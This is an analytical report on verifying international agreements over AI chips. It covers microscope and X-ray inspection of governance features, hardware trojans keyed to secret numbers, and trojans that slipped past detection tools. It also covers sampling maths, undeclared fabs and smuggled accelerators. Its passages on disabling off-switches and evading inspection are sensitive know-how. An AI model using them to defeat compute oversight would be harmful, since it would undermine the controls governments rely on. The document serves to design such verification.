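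Scanning only the block that contains the governance feature can't show whether the rest of the chip depends on it. Inspectors also have to trace the block's connections to the circuits it controls. If the feature is a guarantee processor that all data must pass through, they also have to check that data has no other way in or out of the chip, which could mean examining the whole edge of the die.

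Petrie's embedded off-switch, which spreads thousands of small authorisation blocks across the accelerator, may be easier to check for tampering by a fab. The fab would have to disable most of the blocks to make the chip run without authorisation, so inspectors only need to image a few chosen at random. If the fab had altered half of them, ten random blocks would all look normal in only about one in 1,000 inspections. Ten blocks with 40,000 transistors each cover around 0.004 mm² in total, which takes an hour or two of microscope time per layer to image. Sampling doesn't help against a dishonest designer, who can change the source code that all the blocks share.

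### Looking inside without destroying the chip

Inspectors would prefer a method that leaves the chip intact, so they could check more chips and return them to their owners. Existing non-destructive methods are either too coarse to show individual cells or too slow to cover much of a die.

X-rays can image all the layers of a chip at once. A computer combines pictures from many angles into a three-dimensional model, as in a medical CT scan. Commercial machines typically resolve details of 300 nm to 1 µm, according to Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*. Their own machine, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached 75 to 80 nm on a chip made with a 130 nm process. Scanning 1,200 cubic micrometres took just over 10 hours, and they calculate that two hours would have given a similar picture. The same region took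 about 240 hours with their previous detector. Even at the two-hour rate, 1 mm² of the same circuit would take more than seven months. They also had to thin the chip to a few micrometres before scanning it, so the method isn't really non-destructive yet.

Synchrotrons, which are particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays, have reached an imaging resolution of 4 nm. That is sharp enough to show the smallest wires on a 5 nm-class chip, but each scan covers a tiny area. According to *SLS-2*, researchers in 2017 imaged a region of an Intel chip only 10 µm across at 15 nm resolution. In *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (2022), Batey, Rau and Cipiccia scanned a cube 20 µm on each side in under three hours. Covering 1 mm² would take 2,500 such cubes, or about ten months at that speed.

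The upgrade of the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron near Zurich, was designed to provide about 40 times as much of the X-ray light this imaging needs. If scanning sped up in proportion, scanning a small security block would take about eight days instead of ten months, and a synchrotron could compete with electron microscopes for checking such blocks. Scanning a whole AI chip would still take nearly 18 years.

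Infrared light passes through silicon, so a camera can photograph a die's circuits through the back of the die. The engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has developed a way to do this with chips still in their packages. As *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips* notes, his method can't distinguish individual cells because the light's wavelength is around 1 µm. But it could show whether a chip has the same large blocks in the same places as an approved one. On many accelerators, the back of the die is just under the cooler, so an inspector could reach it fairly easily. Some of the newest processes put power wiring on the back of the die, which would block this view and complicate the Bochum method too.

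Magnetic imaging shows which parts of a chip are active, because every current creates a magnetic field. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, placed a diamond sensor on a reprogrammable chip whose package they had opened. Each image covered about 4 mm by 4 mm, with pixels of 6 µm, and took one to five minutes. They could detect added circuits that made up as little as 0.5% of the logic. In Petrie's example, the 10,000 off-switch blocks together make up about 0.5% of an accelerator's transistors. If the method worked as well on an accelerator, it might be barely sensitive enough to reveal that the whole feature was missing, but it would be far too insensitive to find one altered block.

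| Method | Finest detail | Missing 1 mm² block | One changed cell at 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, commercial machine | 300 nm to 1 µm | visible | not visible |
| X-ray, experimental laboratory machine | 75–80 nm | visible, but slow | not visible |
| X-ray, synchrotron | 4 nm | visible, but slow | perhaps visible, in a very small area |
| Infrared | about 1 µm | visible | not visible |
| Magnetic | about 6 µm | probably visible | not visible |

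Inspectors could normally detect a missing feature by taking an infrared picture of the chip and requesting a signed reply from it. The infrared check works best if the feature is a single large block. An off-switch block is only about 20 µm wide and would look much like the surrounding logic at infrared resolution. Inspectors could check for it more easily by letting a licence lapse and seeing whether the chip stops.

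### Testing how the chip behaves

Functional tests check what a chip does instead of how it is built. For example, an inspector can let the chip's licence lapse and see whether the governance feature responds. These tests are cheap and don't damage the chip. They catch a feature that never works, whether the designer, the fab or the tester is responsible.

Tests of a finished chip don't reveal a governance feature that works until someone turns it off. The chip could contain a hidden circuit that disables the feature when it receives a secret 64-bit number. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible numbers, so an inspector who tried a billion per second would need up to 585 years to find the right one. A state that expected inspections would have good reason to build its chips this way, because the feature would work normally until the state withdrew from the agreement.

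Inspectors might detect the hidden circuit by the power it draws. But according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), power measurements can typically detect changes only down to a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the original design's size. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, that means at least 8 million transistors, while a circuit that recognises a 64-bit number needs perhaps a few thousand.

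Trippel and colleagues explain why combining power measurements with functional tests doesn't solve the problem. Power measurements work best on large hidden circuits, and functional tests work best on simple ones that are easy to set off by accident. Researchers have already built a hidden circuit that is both small and hard to set off. Inspectors therefore need to examine the chip's circuits as well as its behaviour. If the designer put the hidden circuit in the approved layout, inspectors also need to understand what those circuits do.

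### When the designer can't be trusted

Much of the work of comparing the layout, netlist and source code is routine. Before tape-out, chip companies already use software to extract a netlist from the layout and compare it with the intended one. They then compare the netlist with the source code by equivalence checking. *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (Behnam, 2018) describes how this works. The software gives both versions the same inputs and combines their outputs into a single result, which is 1 whenever the outputs differ. A solver then searches for an input that produces a 1. If it proves that none exists, the two versions give the same outputs for every input, including secret numbers that no tester would guess.

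The companies use these tools to find their own mistakes, whereas a verifier would use them to check the work of an opponent who might also have supplied the cell library and some of the software. The verifier would also start from imperfect microscope images instead of a clean layout file. Baker and colleagues call the task of checking whether a scanned layout matches the source code "hardware design attestation" and list it as an open problem.

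Inspectors could run the design software again on the approved code and check whether it produces the same layout, but the designer would probably have to record every setting and use a slower mode that always gives the same result. Otherwise, the software may produce a different layout from the same code. The rerun could also need a lot of hardware, since Baker and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design.

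As of early 2025, Baker and colleagues had found little or no work on most of the verification problems they list, including how to check a finished chip against its approved design. Security researchers normally assume that somebody in the supply chain is honest, but here the designer, the fab and the chip's owner might all be working for the same government. In their 2026 work, Dorschel and colleagues still assume that the design can be trusted.

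#### Proving that the feature works

Once everything matches, the inspectors still have to show that the design itself is sound. The strongest method is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit has some property in every possible state. For example, they might prove that an authorisation block never lets a signal through when its allowance is zero. A hidden code that bypassed the block would make the proof fail, so the inspectors wouldn't have to find the code or even suspect it existed.

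Governance features are in some ways well suited to verification. Behnam notes that security goals are usually hard to turn into exact requirements, since nobody can list everything a chip should not do. "No computation without a valid licence" is much more specific. Each of Petrie's blocks is also small enough that a full proof seems realistic.

It is hard to extend the proof about the block to the whole accelerator. Inspectors need to know that no useful computation can avoid the controlled circuits. That depends on what clever programmers could do with the other circuits, and it's hard to write as a formula. Behnam warns that some hidden functions work only when several components interact, so checking each component separately isn't enough. A proof about the logic also doesn't cover tricks that use the chip's analogue behaviour, such as a circuit that slowly builds up charge until it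 flips a switch.

Researchers have written programs that look for suspicious circuits in designs too large to prove correct. FANCI searches for signals that, like a hidden trigger, rarely affect the chip's output, and VeriTrust looks for inputs that make no difference in any test. Both can flag harmless circuits. Other researchers then designed hidden circuits that got past both programs, in one case by spreading the trigger over several clock cycles. A state that knew which programs the inspectors used could test its design against them in advance.

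Checking may already take up 80% of the effort of designing a chip, and AI-generated designs add to the load because they arrive faster, according to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026). But AI should also help the inspectors. Baker and colleagues expected better automated provers to make formal verification cheaper and more widely applicable, and AI systems have since become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check. This could make the last step practical for whole accelerators within a few years. AI will probably help most with this step, since it involves only files and no etching of samples.

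#### Open designs

Starting from a design that everyone has already examined would avoid much of this work. OpenTitan, for example, is a root of trust with a published design. Rival states could agree on one such block, prove its important properties once, and require every accelerator to include it.

Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, separates the assumption that a chip's design is secure from the assumption that the fab made the chip according to that design. Publishing the design helps with only the first, so inspectors still need to image samples. They also need to trace the wiring around the governance block in case the block is a decoy.

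Bellemare also assumes that nobody learned the chip's secret key during manufacture, which inspectors can't confirm with a microscope. A chip can match its design exactly and still be useless to the verifier if the manufacturer kept a copy of the key, because another computer could then sign replies in the chip's name. Bellemare suggests having each chip derive its key from tiny random differences between its transistors, which the manufacturer can neither choose nor predict. Some commercial chips already do this, but Bellemare says researchers still need to establish how well it resists physical attacks.

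#### What the designer has to reveal

Inspectors need the source code, netlist and layout to carry out all of these steps, and these files are among a chip company's most valuable secrets. Nvidia would not want to give them to an agency with Chinese staff, and Huawei would not want to give them to one with American staff. Even without the files, a competitor could learn a great deal from images of a complete die.

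Baker and colleagues think the loss may be smaller than it looks, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading companies' chip designs. They also suggest technologies that would let a verifier check a file without seeing its contents. However, the verifier would need a separate reason to trust the chips that run those checks.

A narrower disclosure may be easier to negotiate. The company could publish the governance block, reveal the wiring that connects it to the rest of the chip, and keep the arithmetic circuits secret. This works only if the chip is designed so that inspectors can confirm from those parts alone that nothing bypasses the block. Such a chip would be much easier to inspect than one where the company added the feature late, so states would have to agree on the inspection method before companies finish their designs.

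## How could a verifier cover a whole production run and find chips made outside it?

Inspectors can cover a whole production run by examining a random sample of its chips. If they can recognise an altered chip, a few dozen chips are enough to catch a state that alters a tenth of its output. The sample would not include chips made outside the approved system. Inspectors with full access would probably find an undeclared run at a leading-edge fab within months, using records of masks, wafers and memory. A small run of older chips in an ordinary fab would be much harder to find.

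### How many chips to examine

Suppose a run contains *n* bad chips and inspectors pick each chip for examination with probability *p*. One bad chip escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of picking at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices are bad, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. (Their footnote has the right number but describes the formula as the chance of picking none.)

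The inspectors also have to recognise the bad chip. If they do so with probability *q*, the chance of catching at least one falls to

1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*

Inspectors won't usually know *n*, so it can be easier to start from *f*, the share of chips that are bad. If inspectors take *s* random samples from a large run, the chance of catching at least one bad chip is 1 − (1 − *fq*)^*s*. If 1% of the chips are bad and inspectors recognize every bad chip they sample, about 460 samples give a 99% chance of catching at least one, whether the run has 100,000 chips or 10 million.

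| Chance of recognising a bad chip | Detection, 1,000 bad chips, 1 in 1,000 sampled | Detection, 100,000 bad chips, 1 in 1,000 sampled | Samples for 99% detection if 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | over 99.9% | 460 |
| 50% | 39% | over 99.9% | 920 |
| 10% | 10% | over 99.9% | 4,600 |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 46,000 |

Sampling works well against a state that wants a large cluster of altered chips. To get 100,000 altered chips out of a run of a million, the state has to alter 10% of them. Testing 44 randomly chosen chips would then give a 99% chance of finding at least one, if inspectors always recognise an altered chip when they test it. Sampling is much less effective against someone who needs only a few altered chips, for instance to copy a model out of a secure data centre.

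The formulas also assume that each examination has an independent chance of finding the problem. That is reasonable if inspectors miss things because of dust or a badly etched sample. But if the state has found a change that the inspectors' method can't show, such as a swap between two cells that look alike, *q* is zero for every chip and examining more chips doesn't help. If there is a 30% chance that the state has found such a change, sampling can't raise the chance of detection above 70%.

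At the speed estimated earlier for a 1 mm² feature at 5 nm, imaging each chip would occupy one microscope for about 24 weeks. Imaging 460 chips in a year would therefore take more than 200 microscopes, which would cost over $1 billion at $5 million each. Imaging 44 chips in a year would take 20 microscopes, costing $100 million. Aarne and Petrie suggest imaging only some of the sampled devices and giving the others cheaper tests. Inspectors can also request a signed reply from every chip, which finds missing features without sampling.

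Verifiers can save more work by sampling chips by lot. A fab normally moves wafers in lots of up to 25 and prints the whole lot with the same masks, so a mask change affects hundreds of chips. At 31.5 good dies per wafer, 100,000 chips come from about 130 lots. Inspecting one chip from each lot would catch any lot that the fab had altered throughout, again assuming that inspection always recognizes an altered chip. The fab could try to avoid detection by altering only a few wafers per lot, but it would have to swap masks in the middle of a lot, and the lithography machine would log the swap.

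Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) add in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could take some samples midway through production. An unfinished wafer has its transistors but not all of its wiring, so technicians have fewer layers to strip off. Inspectors would still need finished chips to check the later layers.

### Watching approved production

Sampling finds altered chips after the fab has made them. Aarne and Petrie also want to make such chips harder to produce. They would put cameras and staff from each major bloc in every participating facility, check workers' backgrounds for links to intelligence agencies, and ship parts in tamper-evident packaging. These measures would back up the locks that stop machines from printing an unapproved guarantee processor.

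Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and a random draw would assign each lot of chips to a test site. If a state had corrupted one of four test sites, the chance that ten altered lots would all go to that site would be about one in a million.

Another random draw would decide which customer gets which devices, so a state couldn't slip an altered batch through the fab and then buy it. This works if the fab sells to many countries, but not if the chips all stay in the country that made them, as most of Huawei's do, because the altered chips then reach the government that wanted them whatever the draw.

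Rival blocs could also supply parts that check each other. In one version, all data passes through two guarantee processors built to the same specification, one from each bloc, and the device locks if their outputs differ. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trust, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. A third country could also rely on the device if it believed the blocs weren't colluding.

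Two processors protect against sabotage of either one. They don't help if the accelerator has a hidden connection that bypasses both, or if the state diverts accelerators before anyone attaches the processors, so inspectors would still have to image the accelerator and count the dies.

Aarne and Petrie expect that even imperfect oversight of this kind would make subverting production harder than defeating the features on finished devices. They would test the oversight by rewarding outside teams, including intelligence agencies, for defeating it. Their conclusion is convincing for a fab that serves many countries, but less so for one whose owner, workers, customers and police all answer to one government, because the foreign inspectors would then be the only people with a reason to report violations.

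### An undeclared run in a declared fab

A state could also use a registered fab to make chips that it doesn't declare. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This upper limit is useful, but a fab could still hide a lot of production below it. A fab that can process 15,000 wafers a month but declares 12,000 could be hiding 3,000. Making 100,000 accelerators takes 3,200 wafers, so the fab could start nearly all of them within a month.

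Inspectors therefore need detailed accounts. Fabs already put a serial number on each wafer and track it from step to step, so over any period

wafers started = wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + increase in wafers still in the fab

Wafers can be counted individually, so these accounts can balance exactly, unlike accounts of bulk nuclear material, which inspectors have to weigh and measure with some error. The obvious way to hide an undeclared run is to report its wafers as scrap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would count broken and surplus AI chips as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. If the same rule applied to scrapped wafers, a fab couldn't write off 270 wafers a month without showing inspectors the pieces.

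Masks are probably the best place to look. A die without the governance feature needs at least one mask that the verifier hasn't approved, unless the feature is a separate part or the tester fails to activate it. The verifier should find and destroy the old masks when the agreement starts, to stop a state from re-running an older design. A mask shop with the layout can replace them within weeks, but it would have to make dozens of masks for a chip nobody is supposed to be producing, and an inspector there could notice. The largest chipmakers have their own mask shops, which the verifier would have to register too.

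Scher and colleagues propose monitoring HBM production, testing, packaging and server assembly as well as the fabs. Each HBM stack should end up in a declared accelerator, a declared store or certified scrap. The draft would halt production at any facility that inspectors couldn't monitor.

No agreement of this kind exists, so there is no record of how quickly these checks work. The table gives the earliest time each check could reveal an undeclared run, based on when the step it examines happens.

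| Source | Sign of an undeclared run | Earliest time |
|---|---|---|
| Mask shop | masks for an unapproved design | before the first wafer starts |
| HBM accounts | stacks missing from declared accelerators | before the first wafer, if the state stockpiles |
| Lithography logs | exposures that match no declared lot | first days of the run |
| Wafer accounts | missing wafers or too much scrap | first monthly balance |
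| Packaging plant | more accelerators than declared | 3–4 months after the first wafer |
| Staff | a tip or a suspicious interview | any time |

A fab can make an undeclared run harder to see by slowing it down, but this gives inspectors more chances to find it. Suppose inspectors visit once a month without warning, and each visit has a 20% chance of exposing the run. If the fab starts 3,200 undeclared wafers at a rate of 1,000 a month, some of them will be in the fab for about seven months, and the chance of detection is 1 − 0.8^7, or 79%. If it spreads the starts over a year to keep its scrap figures plausible, that period grows to more than 15 months and the chance of detection to about 96%. The 20% is only an assumption, and inspectors who are in the fab every day should find the run sooner.

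All of this depends on access to the building. Checking vehicles at the gate would be nearly useless, because a batch of 3,200 wafers weighs about 400 kilograms and would fit in a van. Gate checks worked for missiles, which are much larger. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the exits of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh or sometimes X-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile.

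Records are also easier to trust when separate companies in different countries keep them, as with TSMC's wafers and Korean memory. China could direct its own mask shops, fabs, memory maker and packagers to falsify their records consistently, so inspectors there would have to rely more on cameras, seals and logs that the machines' owners can't edit.

### An undeclared fab

Aarne and Petrie want registers of both fabs and chipmaking machines. Inspectors would make random visits to check that each machine is still at its registered site and production line. A missing machine would be an early warning, since a new fab needs machines long before it makes its first chip. Scher and colleagues would let a state transfer chipmaking machines only if the treaty's executive council agreed unanimously, partly because a state might join, build up its fabs and then leave.

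*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests tracking key people. It estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication, and describes a secret chip supply chain as very difficult to build. It expresses less confidence in tracking raw materials, because so many of them also go into ordinary chips.

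A new fab takes about two years to build, and satellites can spot it during that time. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists surveillance for new fabs among its basic measures. Identifying what a fab is for is harder than spotting it, because chipmakers openly build fabs every year and a satellite picture can't show whether one will make car chips or accelerators.

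Nuclear inspections have had a similar problem. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the International Atomic Energy Agency's older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Other governments discovered these secret programmes, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a weapon. The strengthened system that followed has had no known major failures, but it has faced few known attempts to cheat. It makes suspect sites easier to inspect, and much of its information about them comes from national intelligence agencies.

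States may not use a legal right to inspect even when they have one. AMC Insights (2026) observes that states have not historically called for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspect site, when a great power backs the suspect. It proposes that anomalies in data such as electricity use or chip exports should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. For a fab, a missing lithography machine would be a good trigger.

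The other main hope is that an insider reveals the secret production. Wasil and colleagues recommend rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers, as well as regular in-person interviews, because a government might stop workers from contacting the verifier. The sampling formula gives a rough estimate of the odds. If 300 people know about a secret fab and each has a 0.5% chance per year of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 78% (1 − 0.995^300).

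China's secret EUV project suggests that 0.5% is too high. Its engineers included former ASML staff who worked under false names, according to Semafor. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, relaying Reuters, says they finished the prototype in early 2025. Reuters made it public that December. If each of the 3,000 people on the programme had a 0.5% chance of leaking, the project would almost certainly not have stayed secret for most of a year. Perhaps few of them knew what they were building, or foreign intelligence agencies learned about it earlier and kept quiet. China also had no duty to declare the project, and nobody was offering its engineers a reward. Still, a verifier shouldn't count on hearing about a secret fab from its staff.

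### Are covert fabs infeasible?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that fabs for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build covertly today, and will probably remain so for some years. They expect covert fabs to become feasible as training a dangerous model takes less computing power. They think hidden data centres will become a problem first, because a fab is larger and easier to find than a data centre big enough for the same violation.

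The first part of the argument holds for leading-edge chips, since only ASML sells EUV machines and it knows where they are. It also holds for nearly every country except China. The House Select Committee says China can't yet make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it wants, but that is a commercial standard. Deloitte judges that Chinese work on DUV with multiple patterning appears effective but much slower and more expensive, and a government that wants one secret cluster may accept the delay and expense.

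Chinese-made lithography machines are the larger problem for the argument. A register based on ASML's sales and customs data would miss them, and as few as five might be enough for a breakout if the machines are accurate. A covert 7 nm-class line would also need hundreds of other machines, skilled staff and a supply of HBM, which is scarce in China. These requirements make a covert Chinese line very unlikely now but possible by around 2030. Inspectors would have to count the machines as they leave the Chinese toolmakers' factories, starting while there are still few of them.

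Older chips are a more immediate problem. By the earlier estimate, a state can match 10,000 H100s with about 3,600 wafers of 28 nm accelerators that need no HBM. It can make them in an ordinary fab that produces chips for cars or appliances, so it doesn't need a secret one. Scher and colleagues say inspectors can easily recognise today's AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices. A 28 nm accelerator with ordinary memory would have only the circuits, which inspectors can't see without opening the chip.

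A violation also takes fewer wafers as the computing power it needs falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s today will need about 1,100 in two years. Their draft treaty would already forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A cluster equal to 1,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in about two months, even at 20% of its peak speed. Making the chips for that cluster at 28 nm would take about 360 wafers, less than 1% of a month's output at a fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month.

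A data centre full of 28 nm chips would probably be easier to find than the production run that made them, which reverses Koopmanschap and Barten's order. They report that satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly from the cooling equipment. In the test they cite, software found every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones. A thousand H100s draw about 1 megawatt, and their chillers look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. The same computing power at 28 nm would draw about 8.5 megawatts, and the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would draw 85 megawatts. A state could spread the chips over several buildings, but training across separate sites is harder.

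A verifier would probably do better to check 28 nm fabs lightly, for instance by comparing their masks with their customers' declared products, and to put more effort into finding unexplained data centres that use a lot of power. Inspecting every 28 nm fab as closely as TSMC's most advanced ones would be expensive and unpopular, because there are far more 28 nm fabs and most have nothing to do with AI.

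### If the state withdraws openly

A state that has expelled the inspectors no longer cares whether anyone detects its violations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, for which they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project.

The checks still affect how long the breakout takes, because they limit what the state can prepare beforehand. If inspectors have destroyed the old masks, counted the HBM and examined the wafers in progress, the state can't start a breakout with a secret stock of any of them. In the earlier HBM example, preventing the stockpile would give other governments five more months to respond.

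Taiwan's packaging plants need large stocks of HBM for their normal work, so inspectors could not treat those stocks as a violation. Inspectors at a fab also cannot see a chip layout that engineers have finished in an office. The checks would therefore do little to slow Taiwan, but they would do more to slow a state with a small chip industry, where a large stockpile would stand out.

Scher and colleagues would also let the treaty's executive council cap the number of AI chips made each year, at a level that allows for replacing old chips and modest expansion. A cap would limit how many chips a state holds when it leaves the treaty. It would lengthen breakout only if states also stopped building fabs, since an idle fab can return to full production. Scher and colleagues estimate that closing the whole supply chain and destroying the existing chips might lengthen breakout to a decade or more,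 but they doubt the extra time would justify these measures.

After a withdrawal, suppliers can also use the registers to identify which machines to stop servicing, and other governments can use them to locate the fabs and data centres. Expelling the inspectors is a clear signal, so the response can start that day.

### Monitoring chips from the outside

A verifier that finds accelerators without governance features can put them in a data centre with cameras and inspectors instead of destroying them, and attach its own devices to measure their power use and network traffic. Koopmanschap and Barten think such measures might work for chips with no security of their own, but call it an open question whether they can cover every case. As a last resort, the inspectors can have the whole building's power cut from a single point.

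Limiting the cables between chips is one of the simpler options. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. This has the same effect as building a limit on links into the chips, and inspectors can check the cables without seeing any of the owner's code. Making enough sensors for millions of chips could take from many months to a couple of years.

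*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such a system doesn't have to be perfect, because a member that cheats on an agreement wants to stay hidden. It borrows a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the gain. If a state that got caught would lose ten times what it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. The model doesn't apply to a state that is ready to withdraw from the agreement anyway.

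External devices work only on chips that the verifier can find. Scher and colleagues say that with current technology, inspectors can't verify how anyone is using a chip without knowing where it is. Secret production is one source of chips at unknown locations, but smuggling is a larger one today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

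AI Futures Project has proposed a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips using customer records and the size of the data centres. The remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million frontier chips would be about 300,000, three times as many as the covert runs considered here would produce. A reader's comment on AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal. The project says its team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain.
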